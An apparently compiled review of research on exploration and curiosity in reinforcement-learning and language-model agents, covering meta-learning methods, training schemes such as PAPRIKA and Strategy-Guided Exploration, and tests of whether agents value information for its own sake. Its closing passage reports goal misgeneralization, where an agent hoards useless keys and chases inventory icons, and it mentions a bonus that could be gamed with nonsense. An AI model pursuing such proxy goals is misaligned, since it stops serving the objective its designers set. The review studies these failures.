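In Frozen Lake, crediting actions for rewards in later episodes raised the score from 0.408 to 0.670. Every episode starts from the same square, so an action can affect later episodes only through what the agent remembers, or by ending the current episode sooner so that later rewards are less discounted. Memory probably matters more, in which case the extra credit mostly rewards gathering information. The gain is therefore the paper's best evidence for instrumental exploration. Some of it may still come from ending episodes sooner, because the agents' worst failure was wasting time by walking into walls.

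### What the random play supplied

The agents had no curiosity reward and took no random actions during the tests. However, all the training data came from uniformly random actions, and before each test the researchers filled the agent's memory with histories of random play.

The training data matter because the hardest part of exploration is often discovering that an unpromising action leads to something useful. Here the random player had already tried every arm and wandered around many lakes, so training only had to work out which actions are worth taking after which histories. It didn't have to produce an agent that could gather such data itself.

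*In-Context Curiosity* (2025) gives a reason to think this coverage was important. Transformers trained on a fixed set of recorded decisions can fail to learn to explore, especially if the records come mostly from experts or contain little exploration. The paper addresses this by adding a form of curiosity to the training objective.

The random histories in the agent's memory had a different effect, which was to vary its early choices. A network that always picks the highest estimate makes the same choice whenever its input is the same, so if its memory had been empty at the start of every run, its first choice in a given task would never have changed. The paper doesn't specify whether the histories came from the task under test. The agent's scattered first choices suggest that they came from other tasks, since otherwise it would already have known a good arm.

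In their earlier paper, *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a larger Llama model on Frozen Lake without credit across episodes. The model avoided holes but often walked the same loop until time ran out, and never saw the rest of the map. To get good results, they had to replace its actions with random ones at the start of each test and phase these out over twenty episodes. They suggested rewarding actions for success in future episodes as one possible fix, which the later paper adopted. The two papers also differ in the model, the reward and the training data, so we can't attribute the improvement to that change alone.

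Even the later agent's exploration looks modest. Rentschler and Roberts mapped where it spent its time on one lake over ten runs. They describe the early episodes as wide exploration, but in the first three the agent spent 85% of its steps on the starting square and the square below, and its recorded share of time at the goal was 0.0%. In episodes 8 to 30 it still spent 73% of its steps on those two squares, although it now sometimes reached the goal. It had certainly learned something about holes, because its share of time in them fell from about 9% to 0.2%.

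The experiments show a learned response to experience. After random training, and with random play in its memory, a greedy agent tried different options and settled on better ones without a bonus for doing so. But the experiments don't show an agent that started without exploration and discovered the value of exploring through its own choices.

### When exploring costs reward at first

*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) describes why an agent that collects its own training data can fail to learn to explore. The information gained by exploring increases reward only if the agent uses it well, and an untrained agent doesn't. If exploring also reduces reward at first, the agent gets less reward overall when it explores, so it learns to avoid exploring. It then never gets the practice it would need to make exploration worthwhile.

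In Dark Treasure Rooms, one of their test environments, the agent moves blindly around a grid with hidden rewards. Each reward is drawn uniformly between −4 and 2, and the agent can collect it again in every episode. A new location gives −1 on average, but a third of the locations have positive rewards, which average 1. An agent that returns only to those gains an average of 1/3 per explored location in each later episode, so exploring increases its expected total reward only if more than three episodes follow.

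Suppose an agent finds a location in the first of ten episodes, and afterwards returns to it with probability q if it is good and never if it is bad. Its expected total is

−1 + 9 × q/3 = 3q − 1.

This is positive only if q is above 1/3. Early in training, the agent is well below that threshold because it also goes back to bad locations.

Norman and Clune compared three meta-reinforcement-learning methods that maximise total reward with their own method, First-Explore. In their bandit, each lifetime lasted 100 pulls. One arm always gave a reward of 0.5, and the others averaged 0, though some of them were better than the fixed arm. The third environment, Ray Maze, contained rewards and penalties that look alike.

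| Method | Bandit | Dark Treasure Rooms | Ray Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 2.0 | 0.47 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD | Not included | 0.2 | 0 |
| HyperX | Not included | −0.2 | 0.07 |
| Thompson sampling | 123.3 | Not included | Not included |
| Random actions | 5.2 | −5.5 | −0.23 |

In four of five training runs on the bandit, RL² learned to pull the safe arm every time and earned exactly 50. In the maze, RL² and VariBAD learned to spin on the spot, which avoids every penalty. When the researchers set the safe arm's reward to 0, RL² explored and did well. RL² had therefore failed to explore because exploring initially lowered its reward.

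HyperX failed even though it has a curiosity bonus, which starts high and fades to zero during training. Such a bonus helps an agent find rare rewards, but the agent can still learn from the task reward to avoid exploring when exploration lowers that reward. In the treasure rooms, HyperX moved more than the other two, but mostly to places it had already visited.

First-Explore avoids the trap by training two policies on different goals. The exploit policy is trained to maximize reward in one episode, using the record of earlier exploration. The explore policy is trained to produce episodes after which the exploit policy earns more than before, and the reward from the exploring episodes themselves doesn't count toward this goal. After training, First-Explore tests how many episodes of exploring give the highest total reward, then uses that number for new tasks. The signal for exploring still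 comes from task reward, but the designers decided in advance that one policy should explore.

This separation has its own drawbacks. The explore policy ignores penalties, so a kitchen robot trying a new recipe might put people at risk while it gathers information. The policy also looks only one exploit episode ahead, so it won't take a step that only makes later exploration more useful.

A simpler remedy is to count only the reward in the last episode of each lifetime. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes this version of RL², which Stadie and colleagues proposed, and reports that it mostly prevents the collapse into greedy behaviour. It suits tasks where failed early attempts do no harm, such as practice runs. If early losses matter to the designer, the objective wrongly leaves them out.

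Rentschler and Roberts didn't test for this trap. Their bandit had no safe arm that the agent had to give up to explore, and exploring the lake could waste time but not bring negative reward. Their training method might also have reduced the problem. The random player kept exploring however badly the agent was doing, and they calculated the training target as if the agent would choose the best next action. Running their agent on Norman and Clune's bandit would be a good test of the claim that exploitation is all an agent needs.

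More recent results are mixed. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, found that assigning credit across episodes also makes language-model agents explore more. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found in a grid world that meta-reinforcement learning needed a wide mixture of training layouts and reward functions before it worked nearly as well on new tasks as on the ones it was trained on. Their method rewards exploration directly, with a curiosity reward that decays within each lifetime so that the agent explores afresh in every new task.

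### When curiosity emerges and when it doesn't

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, argues that curiosity has no special status among an agent's abilities. Training produces it if it raises reward and leaves it out otherwise. On this view, it emerges only when several conditions hold:

- The environment is too unpredictable for a fixed response to work, but not so unpredictable that information becomes worthless.
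- The agent can turn what it learns into reward. Plants can't, and they are never curious.
- The agent lives long enough to recover the cost of learning, which would explain why the young are more curious than the old.
- The agent can remember what it discovers.

If any of these is missing, curiosity isn't useful and training doesn't produce it. The list overlaps with the three conditions from Rentschler and Roberts, but adds that tasks can be too stable as well as too changeable. If the best action is always the same, the agent can store it in its weights and has nothing to find out.

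*Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) had already tested several of these conditions. The agent chooses between a safe arm that always gives a reward of 0 and an uncertain arm whose average reward is drawn anew each lifetime from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σ. When σ is small, the uncertain arm is almost always worse than the safe one. The reward from each pull of the uncertain arm also includes random noise, so the agent may need many pulls to tell which arm is better.

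If there were no noise, one pull would reveal the arm's value μ. This pull costs 1 on average, and each later pull gains the average of max(μ, 0), because the agent uses the arm only if it beats the safe one. Exploring is then worthwhile in a lifetime of T pulls if

(T − 1) × E[max(μ, 0)] > 1.

| σ | Chance that the uncertain arm is better | Average gain per later pull | Shortest lifetime in which exploring pays |
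|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | 237 pulls |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 14 pulls |
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 4 pulls |

Noise lengthens these lifetimes, because the agent needs more pulls to find out whether the arm is good. Lange and Sprekeler calculated the best amount of exploration for many combinations of σ, noise and lifetime, and found a sharp boundary between those where the best agent explores and those where it never pulls the uncertain arm. Networks trained with RL² learned both behaviours and switched between them roughly at the calculated boundary.

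Near the boundary, where exploring was only slightly better, whether a network learned to explore depended on its random starting weights. The researchers trained 1,000 networks that differed only in those weights. Some learned to explore, while others never tried the uncertain arm. Even when the conditions for exploration to be worth learning are met, a particular training run may not produce it.

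The length of an agent's lifetime also affects how it learns to explore. In a 6 × 6 grid, one small reward always stayed in the same place. Two larger rewards moved between lifetimes, and the largest had the most possible locations. Agents trained for short lifetimes went straight to the small reward. With longer lifetimes they searched for the medium one, and eventually for the largest. They did worse when given more or less time than they had trained with. An agent trained for a short lifetime may therefore look incurious even when it has plenty of time to explore.

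Gwern also points out that artificial agents can avoid some of the limits that make curiosity useful to animals. A kitten has to learn to pounce by playing, because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into it. Robots can copy trained weights and pool their experience, so they can all use what one robot discovers, even if it only becomes useful after that robot's lifetime. They can also learn from simulations and from recordings of what people have tried.

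A large fleet of robots could explore without any curious members. Each robot would act on a different guess about the world until it succeeded or failed, and the shared model would learn from the results. This is Thompson sampling spread over a population. Gwern offers no experiment to support the idea, but the training of Rentschler and Roberts's agents illustrates part of it, since random play supplied varied experience that the agents would otherwise have had to gather. Sharing works less well for facts that apply to only one robot, such as the wear in its joints, and Gwern accepts that each robot would still need some ability to adapt to its own body.

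## Training language-model agents to gather information

Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing. This gives it knowledge it didn't have to gather itself, such as where people keep mugs and how detectives check alibis.

A language-model agent reads a description of its situation, writes an action in words, and reads what happened. Each exchange is added to its context, the text the model uses to write the next action. The agent can therefore adapt to a new task without changing its weights, as an RL² agent does.

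### How prior knowledge affects exploration

Unlike an untrained game agent, which presses buttons more or less at random, a language model starts with strong guesses about what will work. These guesses save a lot of searching but cause trouble when they are wrong. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) call this problem premature exploitation, meaning that the agent acts on what is usually true before it has checked its surroundings. In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated kitchen had to cool a mug in the fridge. It spent its last five steps repeating the correct command while standing in the wrong place, although the reply each time was "Nothing happens."

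Strong guesses also make it hard to learn anything new. Researchers often train these agents with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same task and makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely. If every attempt fails, none is above average and the agent learns nothing about the task. If an agent succeeds 1% of the time, at least one attempt succeeds in only 7.7% of groups of eight.

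Adding randomness to the agent's actions may not help it explore. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone-controlling agent that had to open a menu to change a file's extension. In 16 sampled actions, the agent tapped slightly different points in much the same place and never opened the menu.

Visit counts are also hard to apply to language models. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) converted written solutions to maths problems into lists of numbers, sorted the lists into cells, and counted the solutions in each cell. Most solutions fell into the same cell or neighbouring ones, so nearly all of them counted as familiar. In video games, by contrast, nearly every frame is counted as new.

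### PAPRIKA: rewarding fast success

In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on thousands of small problems that required it to gather information. Their method, PAPRIKA, uses ten groups of tasks.

| Group | What the agent must find | Turns allowed | Training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty questions | A person, place or thing | 20 | 1,499 |
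| Guess my city | The other player's home city | 20 | 500 |
| Customer service | The cause of a customer's problem | 20 | 628 |
| Murder mystery | The culprit | 20 | 203 |
| Wordle | A five-letter word | 6 | 1,515 |
| Mastermind | A four-digit code | 12 | 1,000 |
| Cellular automata | The rule that turns one row of cells into the next | 6 | 1,000 |
| Battleship | Three ships on a grid | 20 | 1,000 |
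| Minesweeper | The squares without mines | 20 | 1,000 |
| Bandit | The lever that pays most often | 21 | 81 |

In the first four groups, a second language model answers the agent's questions. It sometimes declares success by mistake, so a separate judge checks each declared success. The researchers still found three false successes when they read 200 runs marked successful. Ordinary programs run the other six groups.

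Training has four steps:

1. The agent, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempts each training task 20 times, or 100 times for Mastermind, where it rarely succeeds. The program samples its words with more randomness than usual, so that the attempts differ.
2. The agent trains to imitate 17,181 of its own successful runs.
3. For each task, the program pairs the run that succeeded in the fewest turns with a randomly chosen run that failed or took many more turns. This gives 5,260 pairs.
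4. The agent trains to prefer the better run in each pair.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation. For each run, the program adds up log(π/π₀) over the agent's actions, where π is the probability the agent now gives an action and π₀ the probability before this training. If W is the sum for the better run and L the sum for the worse one, training raises

log σ(β(W − L)),

where σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. This can have the side effect of making even the better run less likely, so the researchers add a term for imitating it.

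PAPRIKA rewards good questions only because they shorten the run; it never scores a question for how informative it is. If 64 topics are equally likely, an agent that halves the remaining topics with each question can identify the right one after six questions and name it on the seventh turn. An agent that guesses one topic at a time finds it within 20 turns only 31% of the time.

### Choosing tasks by learning potential

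Producing the runs takes more computing than updating the weights, so Tajwar and colleagues also propose a way to pick the tasks from which the agent can learn most. They define a task's learning potential as

ν = standard deviation of the agent's results / average result,

taken over several attempts. In their experiment, the result was based on the number of turns the agent needed. If four attempts take 4, 8, 12 and 16 turns, the average is 10, the standard deviation is about 4.5, and ν is 0.45. If all four take 10 turns, ν is 0, and there is no better run to learn from.

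Measuring ν for every task would use up the computation that selecting tasks is meant to save, so the program treats the choice among groups of similar tasks as a multi-armed bandit problem. It chooses the group with the highest sum of its average ν so far and a bonus of √(2 log N/n), where n is the number of times it has tried that group and N is the total number of tries. It then draws a task from the group, measures ν and updates the group's average. The bonus shrinks with repetition, as a visit-count reward does, but it only affects which tasks the agent trains on and is never part of the agent's reward.

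The formula would work badly with a pass-or-fail score, because the program would favour tasks that the agent almost never solves. For a task that the agent solves with probability p, ν would be √((1 − p)/p), which is 1 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01.

Tajwar and colleagues tested this selection method on twenty questions, with topics sorted into easy, medium and hard. After three rounds of 250 tasks each, it beat random selection by 1.4% in average success and by 3.3% in the share of topics guessed at least once in four attempts. The gains are small, and the method depends on having sensible groups.

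### What PAPRIKA's agent learned

After training on all ten groups, the agent's success rate was on average 47% higher relative to its starting rate. It also needed fewer turns, and its scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

To see whether the skill carried over to unfamiliar problems, Tajwar and colleagues left one group out of training and tested the agent on it. Success on the bandit rose from 42.25% to 62.25% without any bandit training. Performance on Mastermind barely improved, and they accept that some groups might not benefit or might get worse.

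The bandit result is impressive, but this bandit task favours exploration. The agent pulls levers 20 times and then guesses which one gives a reward most often. Only that guess is scored, so an unrewarded pull uses up a turn but doesn't lower the score. The agent therefore avoids the problem Norman and Clune described, in which early losses discourage exploration.

Some of the gain may also be unrelated to exploration. In the task groups run by a program, an agent fails if it breaks the required answer format. The other program-run groups use a format similar to the bandit task's, so training on them could raise the bandit score just by teaching the agent to follow instructions more reliably. The overall success rate doesn't separate this effect from better choices of lever.

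### Look Before You Leap: rewarding discovery

PAPRIKA rewards success and lets information gathering follow from it. Ye and colleagues reward discovery itself. For each simulated environment, a program reads the game's internal state and lists checkpoints: places the agent can reach, objects it can use, and actions that work, such as opening a particular drawer. The reward for an exploration run is the share of checkpoints the agent finds,

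coverage = checkpoints found / all checkpoints.

This reward resets every run, so unlike most curiosity rewards for game agents, it doesn't fade as training goes on. It also avoids the noisy television problem, because a screen of static gives no reward unless it is on the list. However, writing the list requires access to the game's internals, and that kind of access is rarely possible outside a simulation.

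Before any training, Ye and colleagues asked several models to explore three text-based environments without a task for up to 100 steps: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (simple experiments) and TextCraft (crafting objects from materials). The small model Qwen3-4B covered 28.5% of the checkpoints on average, but only 18.8% after GRPO training on task success alone. In one bedroom, a task-trained agent looked around once and declared itself done, despite explicit instructions to explore.

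Small models seem to have this problem more than large ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5% under the same instructions, without the researchers' exploration training.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on a mix of task runs and exploration runs, in a ratio of five to one. They tested it both with and without a chance to explore before the task. When it explored first, it did so without knowing the task, wrote a summary of what it had found, and then did the task with the summary in its context.

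| Training | Success when going straight to the task | Success after exploring first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Task only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Five task runs per exploration run | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Exploring first helped only the agents that had trained to explore. The others searched shallowly or repetitively and filled their context with notes of little use. The balance between exploration runs and task runs also matters. In ALFWorld, the five-to-one mixture gave the best results, and agents trained mostly on exploration did worse than those trained only on tasks.

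Training on exploration alone doubled the success rate on tasks, even though the agent had never received a reward for completing one. It probably learned how these environments work, for example that it can carry only one object and must open a drawer to see inside. Knowing such facts helps in the same three environments but is little evidence of how well the agent would investigate a different one.

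A stronger test used altered versions of ALFWorld, with 274 tasks in each. One moved the objects, another changed what the agent had to do before it could use them, and a third added similar-looking objects as distractions. The agent with mixed training did best when it explored first, and its success rate dropped least. This is good evidence that exploration helps an agent correct outdated expectations, but it doesn't show transfer to a new kind of environment, because the commands and household setting stayed the same.

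### Curiosity-Driven Exploration: rewarding unlikely answers

Dai and colleagues reward novelty in what the agent writes. Their agent solves maths problems, so it has no environment to investigate. The danger is that it settles on one way of solving problems too early. Their method, Curiosity-Driven Exploration, pays a bonus for answers that the model itself considers unlikely. For an answer of T tokens (words or parts of words),

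B = −(1/T) × Σ log π(token),

where π is the probability the model gave each token when it wrote it. The total reward is

r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB),

where r is the reward for correctness, ω and α scale the bonus, and κ caps it at a fraction of r. Without a cap, the model could earn a lot by writing unlikely nonsense.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with ω = α = 1 and κ = 3. The model assigns every token a probability of 0.9 in a confident answer and 0.5 in an unsure one.

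| Answer | B | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and unsure | 0.69, capped at 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Correct and confident | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| Wrong and unsure | 0.69, capped at 0.33 | −0.67 |
| Wrong and confident | 0.11 | −0.89 |

The bonus therefore favours unusual correct solutions and penalises confident mistakes most. Under ordinary GRPO, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its correct ones, but with the bonus it stayed more confident in its correct answers.

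A second version works with training methods that learn a value function. It trains several value estimates on different samples of the data and adds a reward bonus where they disagree. The bonus shrank during training, and the estimates disagreed more on unfamiliar question sets than on the training problems. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta also based a bonus on disagreement, but between predictions of the next observation.

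On four sets of maths problems, the average score rose from 48.2% with plain GRPO to 50.6% when the researchers gave a strong bonus for unlikely answers early in training and then removed it abruptly. When they kept the bonus throughout, the average stayed at 48.2%. The problems differed from those used in training, but all were maths problems, so the gain isn't evidence that the agent would look for information in other kinds of tasks.

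### Strategy-Guided Exploration: varying the plan

Strategy-Guided Exploration gives no reward for exploring. Szot and colleagues reward task success alone and change how the agent produces its attempts:

- Before each action, the agent writes a short strategy.
- The program samples the words of the strategy with more randomness than the words of the action.
- In some attempts, the agent sees a strategy from an earlier attempt at the same task. It either criticises a failed strategy and writes a new one, or takes a successful one as inspiration.

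With Strategy-Guided Exploration, the phone agent that had kept tapping in much the same place tried several parts of the screen, each for a different reason, and one of its taps opened the right menu. In a coding environment, the original model solved 69% of the training problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. Strategy-Guided Exploration reached a success rate of 73% per attempt, so it must have learned to solve some problems that the original model failed in all 2,048 attempts. The best competing method reached 64% per attempt, and a version of random network distillation adapted to language models did worse than plain GRPO.

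The agents also did better on tasks they hadn't trained on.

| Environment | Before training | GRPO | Strategy-Guided Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 13.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Phone control | 16.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |
| Household rearrangement | 42.6% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| Using apps through code | 47.8% | 49.3% | 66.6% |

Szot and colleagues trained a separate agent for each environment, so the tests mostly measured performance on new tasks in a familiar setting, although the phone tests included four apps absent from training. The method also needs a model that can generate different strategies, and it barely helped a model with 600 million parameters.

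Most of this exploration happens across attempts rather than within them. The agent follows different plans in different attempts, and training reinforces the plans that succeed, much as in Gwern's fleet of robots. The trained agent can benefit from this exploration without exploring much itself.

### MR-Search: learning from earlier attempts

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Its method, MR-Search, applies the idea behind RL² to repeated attempts at the same question. The agent searches and answers, is prompted to reflect on its answer, then tries again with the earlier attempt in its context. Training rewards each attempt for a correct answer and also credits it with the rewards of later attempts.

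Suppose the agent answers a question wrongly twice and then correctly twice, while other runs on the same question average 0.4 on every attempt. Relative to that average, its rewards are −0.4, −0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. Using only the first attempt's own reward would discourage whatever the agent did in that attempt. Adding the rewards from later attempts brings its total to 0.4, which encourages the same behavior. Removing this credit for later attempts lowered average accuracy from 46.0% to 43.8% for a model with 7 billion weights.

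Xiao and colleagues also tried leaving the first two attempts unrewarded, so that the agent would lose nothing by using them to explore. In the example, the first attempt then earns 1.2, all of it from the last two attempts. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 43.2% on ASearcher, a set of questions that require long searches. It fell on all seven other question sets, for example from 50.2% to 48.3% on one and from 43.6% to 39.4% on another. An agent can often answer easier questions on the first attempt, so leaving that attempt unrewarded removes a useful training signal.

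The agent trained on two of these seven question sets. On the other five, the standard version averaged 44.9%, compared with 41.0% for Search-R1, a similar agent that trained on single attempts. The first agent also kept improving when the researchers allowed more attempts than it had in training. Both results show transfer to new questions, but the search tool and the collection of articles stayed the same.

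### Being able to find out and wanting to

An agent can be good at finding information and still have no interest in it when no task calls for it. If anything, PAPRIKA's training discourages such an interest. In a game of twenty questions, for example, an agent that has worked out the answer might ask one more question because the topic is interesting. That run can't be the preferred one if another run skipped the question and finished a turn earlier. Tajwar and colleagues describe their aim as gathering only the information a task requires, whether or not this counts as curiosity.

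The tests also make it hard to see what the agents would do unprompted, because in most tests the agents are told to do what is being measured.

| Method | What the agent receives in the tests |
|---|---|
| PAPRIKA | A problem that it can solve only by gathering information, often with advice to do so |
| Look Before You Leap | An instruction to explore, or just the task |
| Strategy-Guided Exploration | A task, with a request for a strategy before each action |
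| MR-Search | A question, then a prompt to reflect and try again |
| Curiosity-Driven Exploration | A maths problem |

In MR-Search, the agent uses extra attempts well, but the reflection prompt starts each one, so the agent doesn't have to decide to make them. In Curiosity-Driven Exploration, the best schedule removes the bonus before training ends, so the last part of training rewards only correctness. Strategy-Guided Exploration stops showing the agent its earlier strategies after training. The higher scores of these last two agents show what they learned from exploring, but not whether they still explore.

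In one version of Look Before You Leap, the agent goes straight to the task. This version comes closest to testing whether agents explore without being told to. In the failed runs that Ye and colleagues examined, agents trained only on tasks sought information at a rate of 1.0%, compared with 7.5% for agents with mixed training. The agents with mixed training also repeated actions less often (24.9% against 63.4%) and recovered from errors more often (20.1% against zero). Some of the exploratory behaviour therefore carried over without an instruction to explore. However, these figures cover only failures, and the two kinds of agent may have failed at different tasks. The agents also had a task to finish, so an agent that explores only because it helps with tasks could produce the same figures.

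## Testing whether an agent seeks novelty as an end or as a means

As long as information helps an agent get reward, an agent that seeks information for its own sake and one that seeks only reward will behave alike. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to make the information useless, or make the agent give up more reward to get it than it brings, and see whether the agent still seeks it.

### Offering an answer that comes too late

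In the two-lever problem with one pull left, the known lever gives 0.5, and the unknown lever gives 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. Learning what the unknown lever gives before choosing is worth 0.15 in expected reward. But if the program locks in the agent's choice of the known lever before offering to show what the unknown lever would have given, the answer is worth nothing to a reward-seeking agent, because it has no decision left to make.

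The program should deduct a little reward for seeing the answer and raise the deduction until the agent declines. Without a deduction, looking is weak evidence of curiosity, because an agent that cares only about reward loses nothing by it. An agent that values the answer only for its usefulness will accept a deduction of up to 0.15 before choosing and none afterwards. If it also values the answer in itself at 0.10, it will accept up to 0.25 before and 0.10 afterwards. An agent that accepts 0.15 both times is ignoring whether it can use the answer. It may value answers in themselves, or it may have learned a habit of requesting them because doing so usually increased its reward in training.

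Letting an agent give up reward to see an answer, then offering it the same trade again, can help to show whether it wants to know the answer or has just learned a habit of pressing the "show" button. Ady (2023), in *Specific Machine Curiosity*, argues that curiosity about a particular question should stop once it is satisfied. An agent that wanted to know, and remembers what it saw, therefore has no reason to make the trade again, while one acting from habit may well do so.

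### Charging through the levers

The experimenter can also measure the value of finding out from the levers' rewards alone, without a separate fee. On the last pull, the unknown lever is worth 0.3 + b to an agent that values finding out at b. The agent prefers it to a sure 0.5 only if b is above 0.2. To measure b more exactly, the experimenter varies the known lever's reward, c, until the agent switches levers. At that point c = 0.3 + b, so an agent that switches at 0.42 values finding out at 0.12.

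With more pulls left, the information becomes useful, and the switching point rises even for an agent with no taste for it. If n pulls remain, staying with the known lever yields cn, while trying the unknown lever first yields b + 0.3n + 0.7c(n − 1). These are equal when

c = (0.3n + b)/(0.3n + 0.7).

| Pulls left | Switching payment if b = 0 | Switching payment if b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
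| 2 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

A taste for novelty worth 0.1 moves the switching point by 0.10 on the last pull but by less than 0.03 when ten pulls remain. Ordinary exploration tests are therefore poorly suited to detecting such a taste, because they leave the agent plenty of time to use what it finds.

The agent has to see both the payment and the number of pulls left, and it should have trained with many values of each. Otherwise a payment of 0.35 is itself new to the agent, and its response is hard to interpret. A positive result is also stronger evidence if training included single-pull episodes, because the agent could then have learned what a last pull is, and the task reward could have trained it not to waste that pull.

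### Removing the usefulness after training

Another approach starts with information that really is useful. Suppose a corridor splits into two branches, with food at the end of one, and a sign in a side room shows which. The agent trains until it reliably reads the sign and then goes to the food. The experimenter then does the following:

1. Freeze the weights, so that no reward can change the policy further.
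2. Put food at the end of both branches, in plain view, and leave the sign working.
3. Count how often the agent still visits the side room.
4. Count how often it visits an equally distant room with a blank wall.
5. Move the sign further away until the agent stops going.

The agent can still earn reward from its task, but the task no longer gives it a reason to read the sign. The longer the detour, the more reward the agent gives up. If the food is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.99 per step, a detour of 10 steps reduces the food's value by about 0.1 and one of 50 steps by about 0.4. The blank room is for detecting agents that just wander.

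### Habit, misjudged time and plain error

An agent can appear to give up reward for useless information without valuing that information, for instance because it misjudges how much time is left. If it mistakes one remaining pull for two, it switches at 0.46, exactly like an agent that values finding out at 0.16. If it mistakes one pull for three, it switches at 0.56. Such mistakes are plausible, because Lange and Sprekeler's agents did worse when they had more or less time than in training, which suggests that training had fitted their behaviour to a particular lifetime.

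The test can avoid this problem by offering information that would be useless however long the agent had. Suppose the known lever gives 0.5, and the unknown lever always gives 0.3 or always gives 0.4, with equal chances. If the agent has learned that unknown levers of this kind are never better, it has no task-related reason to try one, however many pulls it thinks remain. Trying it once gives up 0.15 of reward on average, so an agent should do so only if it values finding out at more than 0.15. Zheng and colleagues' object B had this structure, since it could never beat object C, and their learned reward steered agents away from it. But they tested that reward on the same kind of lifetime they had trained it on. Their result shows that task reward can teach an agent to avoid useless information, but not that agents do so without such training.

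An agent that sometimes picks a lever at random will waste some last pulls, so counting wasted pulls will make it look curious. If its mistakes are equally likely in both directions, they make its switch between levers more gradual but don't change the payment at which it takes each lever half the time. The experimenter should estimate that payment instead, over many trials.

By contrast, a Thompson sampler would choose the unknown lever on the last pull 30% of the time, because that is how often it guesses that the lever is good. This rate would be the same whether the known lever gives 0.35 or 0.95.

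| Agent | Switching payment on the last pull | Unknown lever that can't be better | Answer it already has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates usefulness only | 0.30 | Never tries it | Doesn't pay |
| Also values finding out at 0.2 | 0.50 | Tries it once | Doesn't pay |
| Mistakes one pull for three | 0.56 | Never tries it | Doesn't pay |
| Thompson sampler | None; takes the unknown lever 30% of the time | Never tries it | Doesn't pay |
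| Has a habit of trying unfamiliar levers | None; always takes the unknown lever | Tries it | Depends on the habit |
| Makes random mistakes | 0.30, with a gradual switch | As often as a familiar lever with the same average pay | Sometimes pays |

An agent that likes gambling would also switch late. To check for this, an experimenter can add a third lever that gives 1 with probability 0.3 on every pull, independently of earlier pulls. On the last pull, it offers the same odds as the unknown lever, but its result reveals nothing lasting about it. Only the difference between the switching points for these two levers should count as a preference for finding out.

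Habit is the hardest explanation to rule out, because in a small network a habit and a drive may be the same thing. Habit becomes less plausible if the agent stops seeking information when it must sacrifice too much to get it, ignores answers it already has, and makes sacrifices for a kind of answer it never met in training. Even then, the tests show only that the agent pursues information beyond its usefulness, not that it represents knowledge as something worth having, which is a further step in Soares's distinction between a drive and a goal.

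### Why ablations don't settle it

Researchers often study exploration through ablations, removing one ingredient at a time to see what changes. Rentschler and Roberts did this with repeated tasks, memory and credit assignment across episodes. Whether removing a condition that makes exploration useful is like the test with the sign depends on whether the agent trained before or after the removal.

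Rentschler and Roberts appear to have trained a new agent for each setting in two of the three ablations. They chose the training batch size according to the agent's memory length, and they refer to an agent "trained with" an episode discount of zero. The paper doesn't specify whether they also trained new agents when they varied the number of repeats. Training an agent where exploring is useless can show that exploration doesn't emerge there, but not what an agent that already explores would do once exploring stopped being useful.

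The missing experiment would be easy to run. Researchers would freeze the agent that trained with 30 repeats and give it a new bandit after every pull. One arm would need a visible, fixed payout, because if all the arms are equally unknown, the agent gives up no expected reward by trying any of them.

Two other features of these experiments make it hard to tell whether the agent seeks novelty as an end or as a means. Rentschler and Roberts define exploration as acting to acquire information, but they measure it mainly by total reward. Useless exploration lowers total reward, so by this measure an agent with a strong drive for information would look like a poor explorer. Their tasks also ended at random, with the same probability after every episode, so the agent could never know that a pull was its last.

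In some Frozen Lake trials, the agent found the goal early by chance and then stopped exploring. An agent that explored as a means to reward would do this, but so would one that doesn't seek information and always takes the action with the highest estimated value.

### Keys, chests and shields

Experiments with objects provide direct evidence that agents keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. The agent picked up keys by walking over them and used up one key for each chest it opened. It earned reward only for opening chests.

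The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. Every key was useful there, so an agent did well if it gathered all the keys it could find and opened chests along the way. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

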